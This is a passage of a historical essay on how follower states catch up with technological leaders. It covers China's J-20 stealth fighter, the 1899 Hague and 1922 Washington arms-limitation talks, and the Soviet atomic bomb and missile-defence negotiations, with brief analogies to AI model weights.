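Gilli and Gilli contrast the German case with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. They dispute that Gerschenkron's advantage of backwardness still applies to advanced weapons. A follower saves time and money only if it can easily acquire the skills and equipment needed to use foreign knowledge (its *absorptive capacity*) and the knowledge reaches it before the weapon is obsolete. They argue that both conditions have become much harder to meet as weapons have grown more complex.

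A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of possible conflicts between components grows much faster than the number of components. 300 components form about 45,000 pairs, and 300,000 form about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software adds to the problem. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 on 1.7 million, and the later F-35 on 5.6 million.

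Stealth aircraft must also be built very precisely. On one American aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch made it more visible to radar. Car and airliner factories do not normally need such precision, so a country cannot convert them to stealth aircraft the way Germany adapted Krupp's steelworks to battleships. Soviet spies once obtained information on how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

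Much of the necessary knowledge is also *tacit*: people acquire it through experience and cannot fully write it down. No single engineer has all of it, so a spy who recruits one gets only a fragment. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth attack aircraft, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. Even the original maker can lose tacit knowledge. The United States needed ten years and over $90 million to recreate a nuclear warhead material it had made in the 1980s, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left.

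China's stealth fighter, the J-20, had serious weaknesses when it entered service in 2017. Its sides and rear were easier to detect than the F-22's, and its engines could not sustain supersonic flight without afterburners, even though China had spent about $22 billion on developing combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015. China should have had an easier time than Germany. Its economy grew by 3,092% between 1991 and 2017, against 88% for Germany between 1890 and 1916, and it had licences and technical help from Russia. Hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters, and China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia.

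The evidence is strongest on engines and weaker on electronics. Gilli and Gilli had little direct information about the J-20's radar and data processing, so they inferred problems from Chinese reports of trouble with its flight-control software.

The comparison of German and Chinese speeds also uses two different starting points. The German figure of three to five years runs roughly from *Dreadnought*'s appearance to the arrival of comparable German ships, while the Chinese figure of more than twenty years runs from the start of the J-20 programme. The J-20 entered service about twelve years after the F-22, which is still more than twice the German delay, and the lag is longer for an aircraft as good as the F-22. Measured from the start of each programme, both aircraft took about twenty years, so copying saved China almost no time, whereas the imitators Mansfield studied took about 70% as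 long as the original inventors.

Gilli and Gilli say that China saved only 14–20% on the cost of each aircraft, but the figures they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22, give a saving of 16–30%. Neither range is a good measure of what copying saves, because copying mainly reduces the cost of research and development, while the price of each aircraft also depends on wages and on how many the factory makes.

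Stealing an AI model's weights is more useful than stealing plans for an aircraft, because the weights are the finished product. But they would not give the thief the experience needed to train a successor, so the argument about tacit knowledge applies better to keeping up with a leader than to a single theft.

### Published replies

Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, largely agreed about the most advanced weapons. In *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (The Diplomat, 2019), he observed that the argument contradicts a common assumption in international relations that military technology spreads fairly smoothly among great powers.

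In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Farley objected mainly to the choice of cases. *Dreadnought* combined guns, turbines and armour that already existed, whereas stealth required new technology. A difference between the two might therefore show that some inventions are harder to copy than others, not that copying has become harder over time. Farley also thought the article he was criticizing neglected export controls and the arms trade, which affect what a follower can buy.

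Gilli and Gilli answered in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that China's difficulties went beyond stealth. China also lagged in engines and aerospace software, and had trouble with the J-15, a carrier fighter based on a Soviet design more than thirty years old. This is a good answer to the claim that stealth alone explains the delay, but two cases a century apart still cannot establish a steady trend. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues continued the debate over the article's claims in *Correspondence* (*International Security*, 2019). Gilli and Gilli had listed Michael Horowitz among the scholars who thought specific military technologies were not difficult to copy.

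### Chinese combat aircraft since 2019

China has since built the J-20 in large numbers. *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) collects estimates of the fleet's size based on serial numbers, satellite images and the number of units flying the aircraft.

| Date | Estimated J-20s | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | about 50 | Built, probably including pre-production aircraft |
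| Late 2022 | at least 200 | Delivered |
| Early 2023 | at least 150 | In front-line service |
| Mid-2024 | about 195 | In service |
| Late 2025 | about 300 | In service |
| Mid-2026 | about 500 | Delivered |

The estimates do not quite agree. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, put production at about 120 a year in late 2025. At that rate, 300 aircraft would have grown to roughly 400 by mid-2026, not 500. Some may have been built but not yet delivered when RUSI counted, and 19FortyFive notes that others dispute the figure of 120. Even the lower total is more than twice the United States' 185 F-22s, of which 143 are assigned to combat units.

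The United States has other stealth fighters besides the F-22, so the comparison exaggerates China's position. In early 2025 an American general, Doug Wickert, predicted that by 2027 China would have five aircraft of this generation for every three the United States had stationed west of the International Date Line. The United States could send more from elsewhere. Still, RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* judges that Chinese air power in 2025 posed a fundamentally different level of threat to American dominance than it had in 2020.

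Engines have improved more slowly. Three of the four J-20s that flew at the 2018 Zhuhai air show used Russian engines, which suggested that China did not trust its own. By 2026, China was building J-20s with Chinese engines instead. But the improved J-20As that rehearsed for the Zhuhai show on 4 December still had engines from the older WS-10 series (Newdick, 2026, *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*). The more powerful WS-15, which China designed to let the J-20 sustain supersonic flight without afterburners, flew on a prototype in 2023. Nobody outside China seems to know how many aircraft in service have it. The WS-15 may still have problems, or the air force may consider later WS-10s good enough.

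Chinese state media are more confident. Li (2026), in *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S*, quotes a commentator who says the domestic engines already allow sustained supersonic flight, and experts who say the J-20 marks a shift "from follower to leader". The J-35A lends some support to the second claim. China put this second stealth fighter into service in mid-2025 and is already upgrading it, according to El Español's *China moderniza el caza J-35A tras solo un año en servicio* (2026).

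China has also flown two next-generation prototypes, the J-36 and J-50. Their first tests were in December 2024, according to an American government report cited in Army Recognition's *China accelerates development of sixth-generation fighters J-36 & J-50*. The J-20 entered service about six years after it first appeared, so at the same pace the new aircraft would enter service around 2030. Until then, outsiders have little basis for saying whether they match American designs.

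Gilli and Gilli were right that China could not quickly copy every part of the F-22, and China's slow progress on engines supports them. They did not claim that China would never succeed, but a reader who took their title as a forecast of the military balance would have underestimated how much China could gain by building many somewhat inferior aircraft.

### Delay and production

A little arithmetic shows how the difficulty of copying and the capacity to produce combine. Suppose that a leader builds L ships a year, and that a follower starts delivering equally good ships D years later at F a year. After t years the leader has Lt ships and the follower has F(t − D). The two fleets are equal when

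t = D × F ÷ (F − L)

A follower that starts three years after the leader and builds six ships a year to the leader's four catches up nine years after the leader started. If it builds only five a year, it takes fifteen years. If it starts twelve years late, it takes 36 years even when it builds six a year. A follower that builds no faster than the leader never catches up, however quickly it copies.

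If Germany had copied *Dreadnought* faster, it would have had more modern ships in 1909, but Britain would still have outbuilt it. China's delay was much longer, but the United States stopped producing the F-22 in 2011, and China's J-20 fleet passed the F-22 fleet in about 2023 or 2024. If the United States had kept adding 20 F-22s a year after 2011, it would now have about 485, close to the highest estimate for the J-20. It built F-35s instead, so it did not stop producing stealth fighters altogether.

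The two variables also affect what a follower should want from a slowing strategy. A cap on the number of new battleships would have helped Germany, because building them was the one thing Britain did much better. But a ban on the all-big-gun design in 1905 would have hurt Germany by preserving the value of Britain's larger fleet of older ships. After the First World War, the naval powers agreed by treaty to limit both the size of individual ships and the total tonnage of each fleet.

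## Arms limits and the weaker power: The Hague in 1899 and Washington in 1922

In 1898 Russia could not easily afford the fast-firing guns that richer armies were adopting, and it called the first Hague Peace Conference partly to avoid buying them. The conference set no limits on guns. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the United States gave up ships it had already begun building, Britain agreed to a fleet no larger than the American one, and Japan, the third naval power, accepted a smaller fleet than either.

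### Russia asks for a pause in artillery

The standard French field gun of the 1880s jumped back a metre or two with each shot, so its crew had to re-aim every time. Its successor, the 75mm gun, had a brake that absorbed the recoil and kept the carriage still. Early prototypes could fire 22 rounds a minute, and France began mass production in 1897–98. Stevenson (2018), in *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914*, credits the gun with making French artillery superior to German artillery for a decade. Germany had just committed 140 million marks to a new gun, the FK 96, which had no recoil brake and fired five to nine rounds a minute.

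The Russian war minister, Aleksey Kuropatkin, told Tsar Nicholas II about both guns in February 1898. Russia's guns fired one round a minute. Kuropatkin estimated that replacing them would cost 130 million roubles. The navy and a build-up in East Asia were already taking large sums, and borrowing was becoming harder. Austria-Hungary, Russia's rival, would have to spend 100 million. He proposed that the two countries agree not to replace their artillery for ten years and ban field guns that fired more than three rounds a minute.

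The foreign minister, Mikhail Muraviev, saw that such a deal would leave both countries weaker against everyone else, and expected Germany to resist it. He also thought innovations were almost impossible to stop from spreading. Limits on troop numbers and budgets would be easier to monitor, and might favour Russia, which had a large standing army. According to a newspaper account from nine years later, the Wairarapa Age's *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907), the finance minister, Sergei Witte, also objected that other governments would take the request as evidence that Russia's finances were weak. Witte reportedly suggested inviting all the powers to economise instead, which would look like idealism.

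Russia sent out its invitation in August 1898. Best, in *Peace conferences and the century of total war*, thinks the tsar's motives were mixed, since he had also come across a book by the railway magnate Ivan Bloch arguing that new weapons were making war unthinkable. Other governments looked for a selfish motive. The explanation, according to Best, was that Austria-Hungary was re-equipping its artillery and Russia wanted to avoid matching it.

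Russia had little reason to worry about Austria-Hungary, which fitted a spur to the tail of its old gun and did not have a reasonably modern field gun until after 1909. Russia also wrongly believed that Germany already had quick-firing guns, and in the summer of 1898 its war ministry decided that it must acquire them too. Although Russia had called for a pause, it was already preparing to copy these guns by the time the conference met.

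### Two kinds of freeze

Twenty-six countries attended the Hague conference, which opened on 18 May 1899. Russia's military delegate, Colonel Gilinsky, proposed that no army change its type of field gun for an agreed period. Every army could first adopt the new rapid-fire gun, but none could then improve on it, according to William Hull's *The Two Hague Conferences*. The French delegate objected that this would increase spending, because armies with inferior guns would rush to buy the best ones.

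France had another reason to object, because a freeze that let other armies catch up would have ended its lead. French army chiefs feared that Russia would deprive them of the 75mm gun and of a chance to reconquer Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had taken in 1871. A strict freeze, under which every army kept the guns it had, would have protected the French lead but left Germany with the FK 96 and Russia with guns that fired once a minute, so neither version suited both the leader and the followers.

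The delegates first voted on whether a freeze should let everyone adopt the best existing gun. Six countries voted yes according to Wehberg's *Limitation of Armaments*, though Hull counts five. The United States and Italy were the only large powers among them. No country then voted for the freeze itself. Gilinsky explained afterwards that Russia had abstained on its own proposal because the debate had turned it into a ban on catching up. One delegate remarked that the voters had evidently not understood the question.

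The broader limits that Muraviev preferred did no better. Russia proposed that countries not increase their peacetime troops or military budgets for five years. It wanted to exempt colonial forces, and asked the conference to count Central Asia and the Amur region as colonies. The German delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, replied that troop numbers meant little apart from railways, fortresses and length of service, and that military spending was not crushing the German people. German law already provided for the army to grow until 1902 or 1903, so a freeze would have interrupted that growth. Russia also suggested that each government choose a naval budget and keep to it for three years. Critics pointed out that governments would choose high figures to be safe, and Russia itself intended to start about 10% above its current budget.

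Several delegates also doubted that anyone could enforce limits on weapons. During the debate on a similar freeze for rifles, Britain's General Sir John Ardagh said that a country could make a new model in its own arsenals and hand it out only when war began. The Russians answered that good faith and public opinion would prevent this. But France had just done much the same with the 75mm. It had paid for the gun's development from a secret fund and for its production from an account supposedly meant for demolishing the Paris fortifications. It had also worked on other designs to mislead German spies. France first showed the gun in public on 14 July 1899, while the conference was still sitting.

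Even honest governments might have disagreed about what the rules meant. Schwarzhoff asked who would decide whether a change to a rifle was an improvement or a new type. To be sure of complying, a country would have to show its new model to the others and ask for their consent.

Britain, which had the strongest navy, thought most of the agenda at The Hague in 1899 absurd but liked the proposed ban on submarines. Anderson, in *"Jacky" Fisher and the 1899 Hague Conference*, quotes a memorandum in which the director of naval intelligence recommended supporting the ban because the submarine was "the arm of the weaker navy". A ban would have made British blockades more effective. Britain's naval delegate, Sir John Fisher, argued for it on condition that everyone agreed, but the United States and France led the opposition. A stronger power may gladly accept a limit that falls mainly on a weaker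 power's weapons.

The conference did produce rules for settling disputes peacefully and for conducting war on land and at sea. According to the ICRC's *Final Act Of the International Peace Conference*, it also agreed on declarations against expanding bullets, gas shells and bombing from balloons. The delegates called restricting military spending "extremely desirable" and asked their governments to study limits on the size of armies and budgets.

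Russia went on to buy quick-firing guns. Its 1902 model fired ten rounds a minute, broke down often and reached the army slowly. Russia finished re-equipping only after a commission of inquiry in 1911. Austria-Hungary, which Kuropatkin had wanted to hold back, did worse and still had too few modern guns in 1914. Russia therefore probably improved its position against Austria-Hungary more without the ten-year freeze than it would have with one, although it had to pay for the guns.

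### What the naval powers gave up in 1922

The naval race that followed the First World War was mainly between the United States, Britain and Japan. Congress had authorised ten battleships and six *battlecruisers* (ships with battleship guns but more speed and less armour) in the Naval Act of 1916. By late 1921 one of the sixteen was in service and the other fifteen, totalling 618,000 tons, were under construction. Japan planned a fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers by about 1927.

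Each country was therefore planning sixteen ships, but Japan would have found it much harder to pay for them, since its navy already took about a third of the national budget. An encyclopaedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, puts Japan's GDP at 18% of America's at the start of the negotiations, and its strength in *capital ships* (battleships and battlecruisers) at 55%. If ships cost the same in both countries, Japan would have had to spend 5.6 times as large a share of its income as the United States to match the American fleet, or 3.3 times to maintain a fleet 60% as large. If the United States had finished its sixteen ships and kept building, Japan would have fallen further behind, however well it copied American designs.

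The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by offering to scrap fifteen unfinished American ships and fifteen older ones if Britain and Japan made comparable cuts. The resulting *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5:5:3 for the first three. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The parties also agreed to build none for ten years, with a few exceptions, and after that to replace ships only when they were 20 years old.

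The exceptions came from a dispute over *Mutsu*, a new Japanese battleship that the American plan would have scrapped. Under the compromise described in Naval Gazing (2018), Japan kept *Mutsu* and scrapped more of its older ships, the United States completed two battleships that were more than 90% finished, and Britain could build two new ones.

The United States still gave up thirteen of the ships under construction, although it turned two of them into aircraft carriers. Japan gave up fourteen ships from its plan, but it had not yet begun most of them. The United States promised not to build up its fortifications on Guam and in the Philippines, so an American fleet going to war with Japan would have had to cross most of the Pacific without a strong base at the other end. According to Weapons and Warfare, Japan agreed to the 5:3 ratio in exchange for the concession on Guam.

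### The two Katōs

Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, led the Japanese delegation. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he saw limits could work in Japan's favour because the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet. In a message dictated for the navy ministry that December, he argued that a modern war would take more money than Japan had, and that only the United States could lend it the money. Japan therefore had to avoid a war with America, and could not win a building race either. A ratio of 60% was better than whatever ratio Japan would have after ten years of American construction.

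His chief naval aide, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji (no relation), disagreed. Katō Kanji was president of the Naval Staff College and later a leader of the "fleet faction", the officers who opposed the naval treaties. He thought war with the United States was inevitable and demanded a fleet at least 70% as large as the American one. Japanese planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need about 1.5 times the defender's strength. If Japan had 70% of American strength, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, just below that threshold. At 60%, it would be 1.67 times as strong.

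Both men started from America's much greater industrial power. The navy minister concluded that Japan should use a treaty to keep the United States from turning that power into ships. His aide replied that the Americans could build as many ships as they liked once a war had started, so a peacetime limit would not protect Japan, which needed the strongest possible fleet on the first day. He was right that the treaty left American shipyards and steelworks untouched. But his argument assumed that Japan could get 70% by refusing to sign, and without a treaty nothing would have held the ratio even at 60%.

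The disagreement was small in tonnage. A 70% ratio would have given Japan 367,500 tons instead of 315,000, a difference of one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. The 70% threshold was also a rule of thumb, and it ignored the concession on fortifications, which reduced the force the United States could bring to a battle near Japan. The navy minister had the better case, and he persuaded the government to accept the lower ratio.

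### Cruisers, then the end of the treaty

The 1922 treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a country could build. Between March 1926 and August 1929 Japan completed eight cruisers with eight-inch guns. The United States, whose Congress was reluctant to pay for warships, completed its first in December 1929.

The three largest navies closed most of this gap in the rules with a second treaty, signed in London in 1930. It also extended the ban on new capital ships to the end of 1936, as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* records. The table shows how the two treaties limited the American and Japanese fleets.

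| Type of ship | Year of treaty | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 1922 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers | 1922 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers | 1930 | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 1930 | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 1930 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 1930 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

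For the four types limited in 1930, Japan's total allowance was 69.8% of the American one, almost exactly the share the fleet faction had wanted for battleships. The United States also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, which would keep Japan above 70% in that type for some years. Japan built close to its limits while the United States stayed well below its own until 1934, so the actual ratio of Japanese to American modern ships was higher than the permitted one.

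The fleet faction was still not satisfied. Many Japanese officers resented accepting any inferior ratio, and later in 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who had accepted the London treaty. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, which ended on 31 December 1936. In November 1937 it began building *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

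The United States was slow to respond, but in July 1940 Congress authorised 1,325,000 tons of new warships in a single act. Japanese naval planners calculated that their fleet, about 70% as strong as the American one in late 1941, would be about 30% as strong by 1944, and this became an argument for going to war soon.

Japan's relative strength was therefore 55% before the treaty, between 60% and 100% under the limits, depending on the type of ship, and heading for 30% a few years after they ended. That supports the view that the treaty favoured the follower, but it is less clear how much of the benefit came from the treaty. Congress was so unwilling to build cruisers in the 1920s that it might also have refused to finish the 1916 programme. In that case, Japan gave up its freedom to build in return for restraint it would have got anyway. But Congress would probably have finished at least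 the ships that were nearly complete, and it could have resumed building the rest whenever relations with Japan worsened.

The other interpretation, that the treaty locked in the leaders' advantage, fits Britain and the smaller powers better. Britain was heavily in debt after the war, yet it kept parity with a country that could have outbuilt it. France and Italy each accepted a third of the tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States. The replacement rules would also have held Japan to 60% of the American tonnage however fast its economy grew. That would have hurt Japan most if it had been about to overtake the United States, but its GDP was only 18% of America's.

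### Why France refused and the United States accepted

An arms limit would have saved France little money in 1899. France had been mass-producing its 75mm field gun for more than a year, and its rivals would have to pay to match it. In 1921 the United States had yet to spend most of the money for its naval programme, so stopping it would bring immediate savings.

The American government also faced more public pressure than the governments at The Hague had. Peace campaigners crowded into the city in 1899, but governments could offer them arbitration and rules of war instead of disarmament. Before the conference, the head of the British navy, George Goschen, predicted that every power would try to blame another for "the inevitable collapse". In 1921 the Senate voted 74–0 to ask the president to negotiate naval reductions with Britain and Japan. Congress controlled the money for the ships, so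 the administration would have struggled to complete the programme if Congress objected.

Battleships were easier to monitor than field guns. A capital ship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés and journalists could watch, and the treaty limited ships by number and tonnage, so nobody had to decide whether a design was an improvement or a new type. Observers could count ships but could not measure their tonnage, and the parties had no right to inspect, so they relied on one another's declarations. This left some room for cheating, and Japan's *Myōkō*-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by about a tenth.

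Japan also avoided the embarrassment that Witte had feared for Russia, because the leader made the first offer. But the United States still learned how badly Japan wanted an agreement. Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau in New York was reading Japanese diplomatic telegrams, and in one of 28 November Tokyo told its delegation to avoid a clash with America. The delegation was to try for 65% if it could not get 70%, and to accept 60% as a last resort, provided that the powers froze their Pacific defences. Hughes held out for 60% and got it. The intercepts helped him obtain a better ratio, but they do not explain why the United States agreed to a limit, because he had offered to scrap American ships sixteen days before that telegram.

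## The Soviet Union against two American leads: the atomic bomb and missile defence

The United States twice refused Soviet requests to limit weapons in which it led. In June 1946 the Soviet Union asked it to destroy its atomic bombs. The Soviet Union was ten months into a crash programme to build its own but, unlike Japan with its battleships in 1922, had none to give up in return. In 1986 it asked the United States to confine a new kind of missile defence to the laboratory for ten years, and this time it offered to scrap half of its long-range nuclear weapons within five years.

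### The Baruch and Gromyko plans

Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, and license and inspect the rest. It would control uranium supplies, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives.

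Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty to ban atomic weapons. According to a press report from that week, Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he also proposed two committees, one to exchange scientific information and one to advise on preventing misuse.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the authority and its controls | Ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
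| Existing bombs | Dispose of them once the controls work | Destroy them within three months |
| Inspection | By the authority, with free access | None in the treaty; a committee to study safeguards |
| Violations | International punishments fixed in advance | National laws within six months; the Security Council could impose sanctions |
| Security Council veto | None over punishments | Kept |

Each plan required the other side to give up its main advantage first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits, admit inspectors and stop work on its own bomb while the United States still had a stockpile. Baruch set no date for American disarmament, which depended on the controls being "fully effective". If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have lost several years and much of its secrecy, while the United States would have lost very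 little.

A completed Baruch Plan would have been more generous to followers. The authority would have spread its plants around the world and shared what it knew about producing atomic energy. Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only twelve months if it seized one of these plants. That would leave little time to debate a punishment, so he wanted to abolish the veto.

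Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up nine bombs, its entire stockpile in 1946 according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on the historian David Holloway's book of the same name. The Americans would have kept their scientists, reactors and uranium plants, so they could have rebuilt the stockpile long before the Soviet Union finished its first weapon. The plan would have formally closed the capability gap but left most of the Soviet Union's catch-up time in place. However, the United States would have had to hide any secret programme from Congress and the press, while Stalin faced no comparable scrutiny.

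The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, objected that a ban alone had failed before. As Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports, he pointed out that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and bacterial warfare in 1925, and that all the major powers had then researched and stockpiled these weapons. Later that July, Gromyko replied that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation between countries could guarantee control. His answer was weak, because the Soviet government was secretly building a bomb at the time.

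On 30 December the commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

Stalin probably did not want either plan to succeed. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but may not have thought an agreement possible or desirable. Holloway argues that Stalin saw the American monopoly, rather than the bomb itself, as the danger, and that the obvious remedy was a Soviet bomb. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman rejected any deal that would eliminate American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not make its own.

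### What the spies saved

Soviet intelligence obtained a British report in October 1941 that said a uranium bomb was feasible. The government did not act on it at first, because German troops were approaching Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942 and turned it into a crash programme only after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

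The most valuable information came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who worked at Los Alamos. He described how to set off a bomb by *implosion*, using ordinary explosives to squeeze the nuclear material, and provided a sketch of the American design with its main dimensions. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, could not tell his colleagues where the ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, and the physicists investigated them independently.

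Soviet physicists were well prepared to use Fuchs's sketch. *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) describes an unpublished 1941 paper in which Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium explosive. A country without such physicists would have gained much less from the sketch.

The Soviet Union also needed uranium, which Fuchs could not supply, much as a company that copies an AI model still needs chips to run it. In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where to find enough. The Americans made this harder by removing about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany about to pass to Soviet control, buying up foreign ore and restricting exports of equipment. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled 90% of the world's uranium and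 thorium.

Soviet scientists found another 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that this uranium saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors discovered large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them in mining and prospecting. The American restrictions therefore made following far more expensive, but they did not stop a government willing to use prison labour and spend almost anything.

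The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949, a lag of just over four years. Carnegie Quarterly gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviet Union would have succeeded without intelligence about the American bomb. On that estimate, spying saved the Soviet Union 16 to 40 months, or roughly a quarter to just under half of the lag it would otherwise have had. A 1994 newsletter from FAS, an association of American scientists, mentions estimates that spying saved about two years.

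Estimates like these do not capture everything the follower learned from the leader. Anyone who read a newspaper in August 1945 knew that an atomic bomb worked, and secrecy could not have prevented that kind of diffusion. Holloway notes that the Soviet project would have been less urgent without the challenge of Hiroshima.

Copying also did not make the Soviet programme quicker than the American one. The Soviet crash programme took four years, while the United States needed about 45 months from Roosevelt's approval of the idea in October 1941 to the first test. But the Soviet Union had just lost some 26 million people and much of its industry was in ruins, so a richer follower with the same information might well have been faster.

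### Why the Americans expected more time

The CIA expected the American lead to last longer than it did (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). In October 1946 it forecast a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 its forecast was more precise but less accurate, with mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated these dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

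Most of the error came from underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys and assumed that the restrictions on ore and equipment were working. But a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union each month. American factories made only 3–5 tons a year. Calcium of this purity had no plausible use except extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. In June 1947 the analysts discounted this evidence and concluded that known Soviet reserves could not support a project of that size.

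A leader that expects its monopoly to last until 1953 has less reason to bargain it away in 1946. It is hard to say whether a better forecast would have changed American policy, because Truman objected to the lack of guarantees as well as to the loss of the bomb. But the restrictions on uranium weakened one possible argument for a deal, because American officials thought the restrictions were already slowing the Soviet Union.

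### The hydrogen bomb and the Stockholm Appeal

The Soviet Union said nothing about its first atomic test until Truman announced it three weeks later. Burr writes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that Moscow had hoped secrecy would prevent an American build-up. The discovery instead helped prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 government report that called for massive military spending. Truman had already ordered work on a hydrogen bomb that January.

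The Soviet lag on the hydrogen bomb depends on which Soviet test one counts. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, but it weighed many tons, too much for any aircraft to carry. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a device small enough for an aircraft, though fusion provided only part of its power. It tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb, comparable in principle to the American design, on 22 November 1955. A fair comparison therefore gives a lag of about three years, a year less than for the atomic bomb.

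Holloway credits Soviet scientists with developing hydrogen weapons independently. By then they had reactors, uranium, test sites and several years' experience working together, so they depended much less on American research. Slowing that research in 1950 would have been more likely to narrow the gap than slowing it in 1945, when Soviet scientists still needed American results.

Soviet diplomats continued to demand a ban on atomic weapons after 1949. In March 1950 a Soviet-backed peace committee led by the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie met in Stockholm and issued a public petition, known as the *Stockholm Appeal*. The committee demanded an unconditional ban under strict international control, and declared that the first government to use atomic weapons would be guilty of a crime against humanity. The organisers claimed hundreds of millions of signatures, including those of almost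 every Soviet adult.

The appeal condemned first use, which put more pressure on the United States than on the Soviet Union. The Americans had about 300 atomic bombs in 1950 and the Soviet Union only a handful. Western military plans relied on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe. If public opinion had made the bomb unusable, the United States would have lost the benefit of its lead even if it had kept every weapon.

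The Korean War began three months after the appeal, and the United States did not use atomic bombs in it. Public revulsion may have contributed, but American leaders also worried about Soviet retaliation, faced objections from allies and wanted to save their bombs for a war in Europe. The campaign's links with Moscow made it easy to dismiss. The American government prosecuted the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, whose organisation had circulated the petition, for failing to register as a foreign agent, but a judge acquitted him.

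There is no sign that either the Gromyko plan or the appeal slowed American production. The stockpile grew from nine bombs in 1946 to 56 in 1948 and about 2,400 weapons in 1955. Production was slow in the first two years mainly because of technical trouble and a shortage of material. Soviet behaviour probably sped the Americans up more than it slowed them down. Holloway argues that Stalin's efforts to show he was not intimidated, including the blockade of Berlin, reinforced the Western belief that the Soviet Union was aggressive and encouraged the creation of NATO.

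### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme to find ways of destroying Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. It became the *Strategic Defense Initiative* (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", and its ideas included lasers and interceptors in orbit. The Soviet Union already had a missile defence system around Moscow and had experimented with powerful lasers. No country had a space-based defence that it could copy, so it was a follower only with respect to what American laboratories might produce.

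Even an imperfect defence could worry a country that expected its opponent to strike first. If the Soviet Union had 6,000 missile warheads and an American surprise attack destroyed 90% of them, a defence that stopped 80% of the remaining 600 would let 120 through. If a disarmament treaty had cut the Soviet force to 300 warheads, the same attack would leave 30, and only six would get through. The defence would matter more as the arsenals shrank, which is why Soviet negotiators were unwilling to reduce their missiles without limits on defences.

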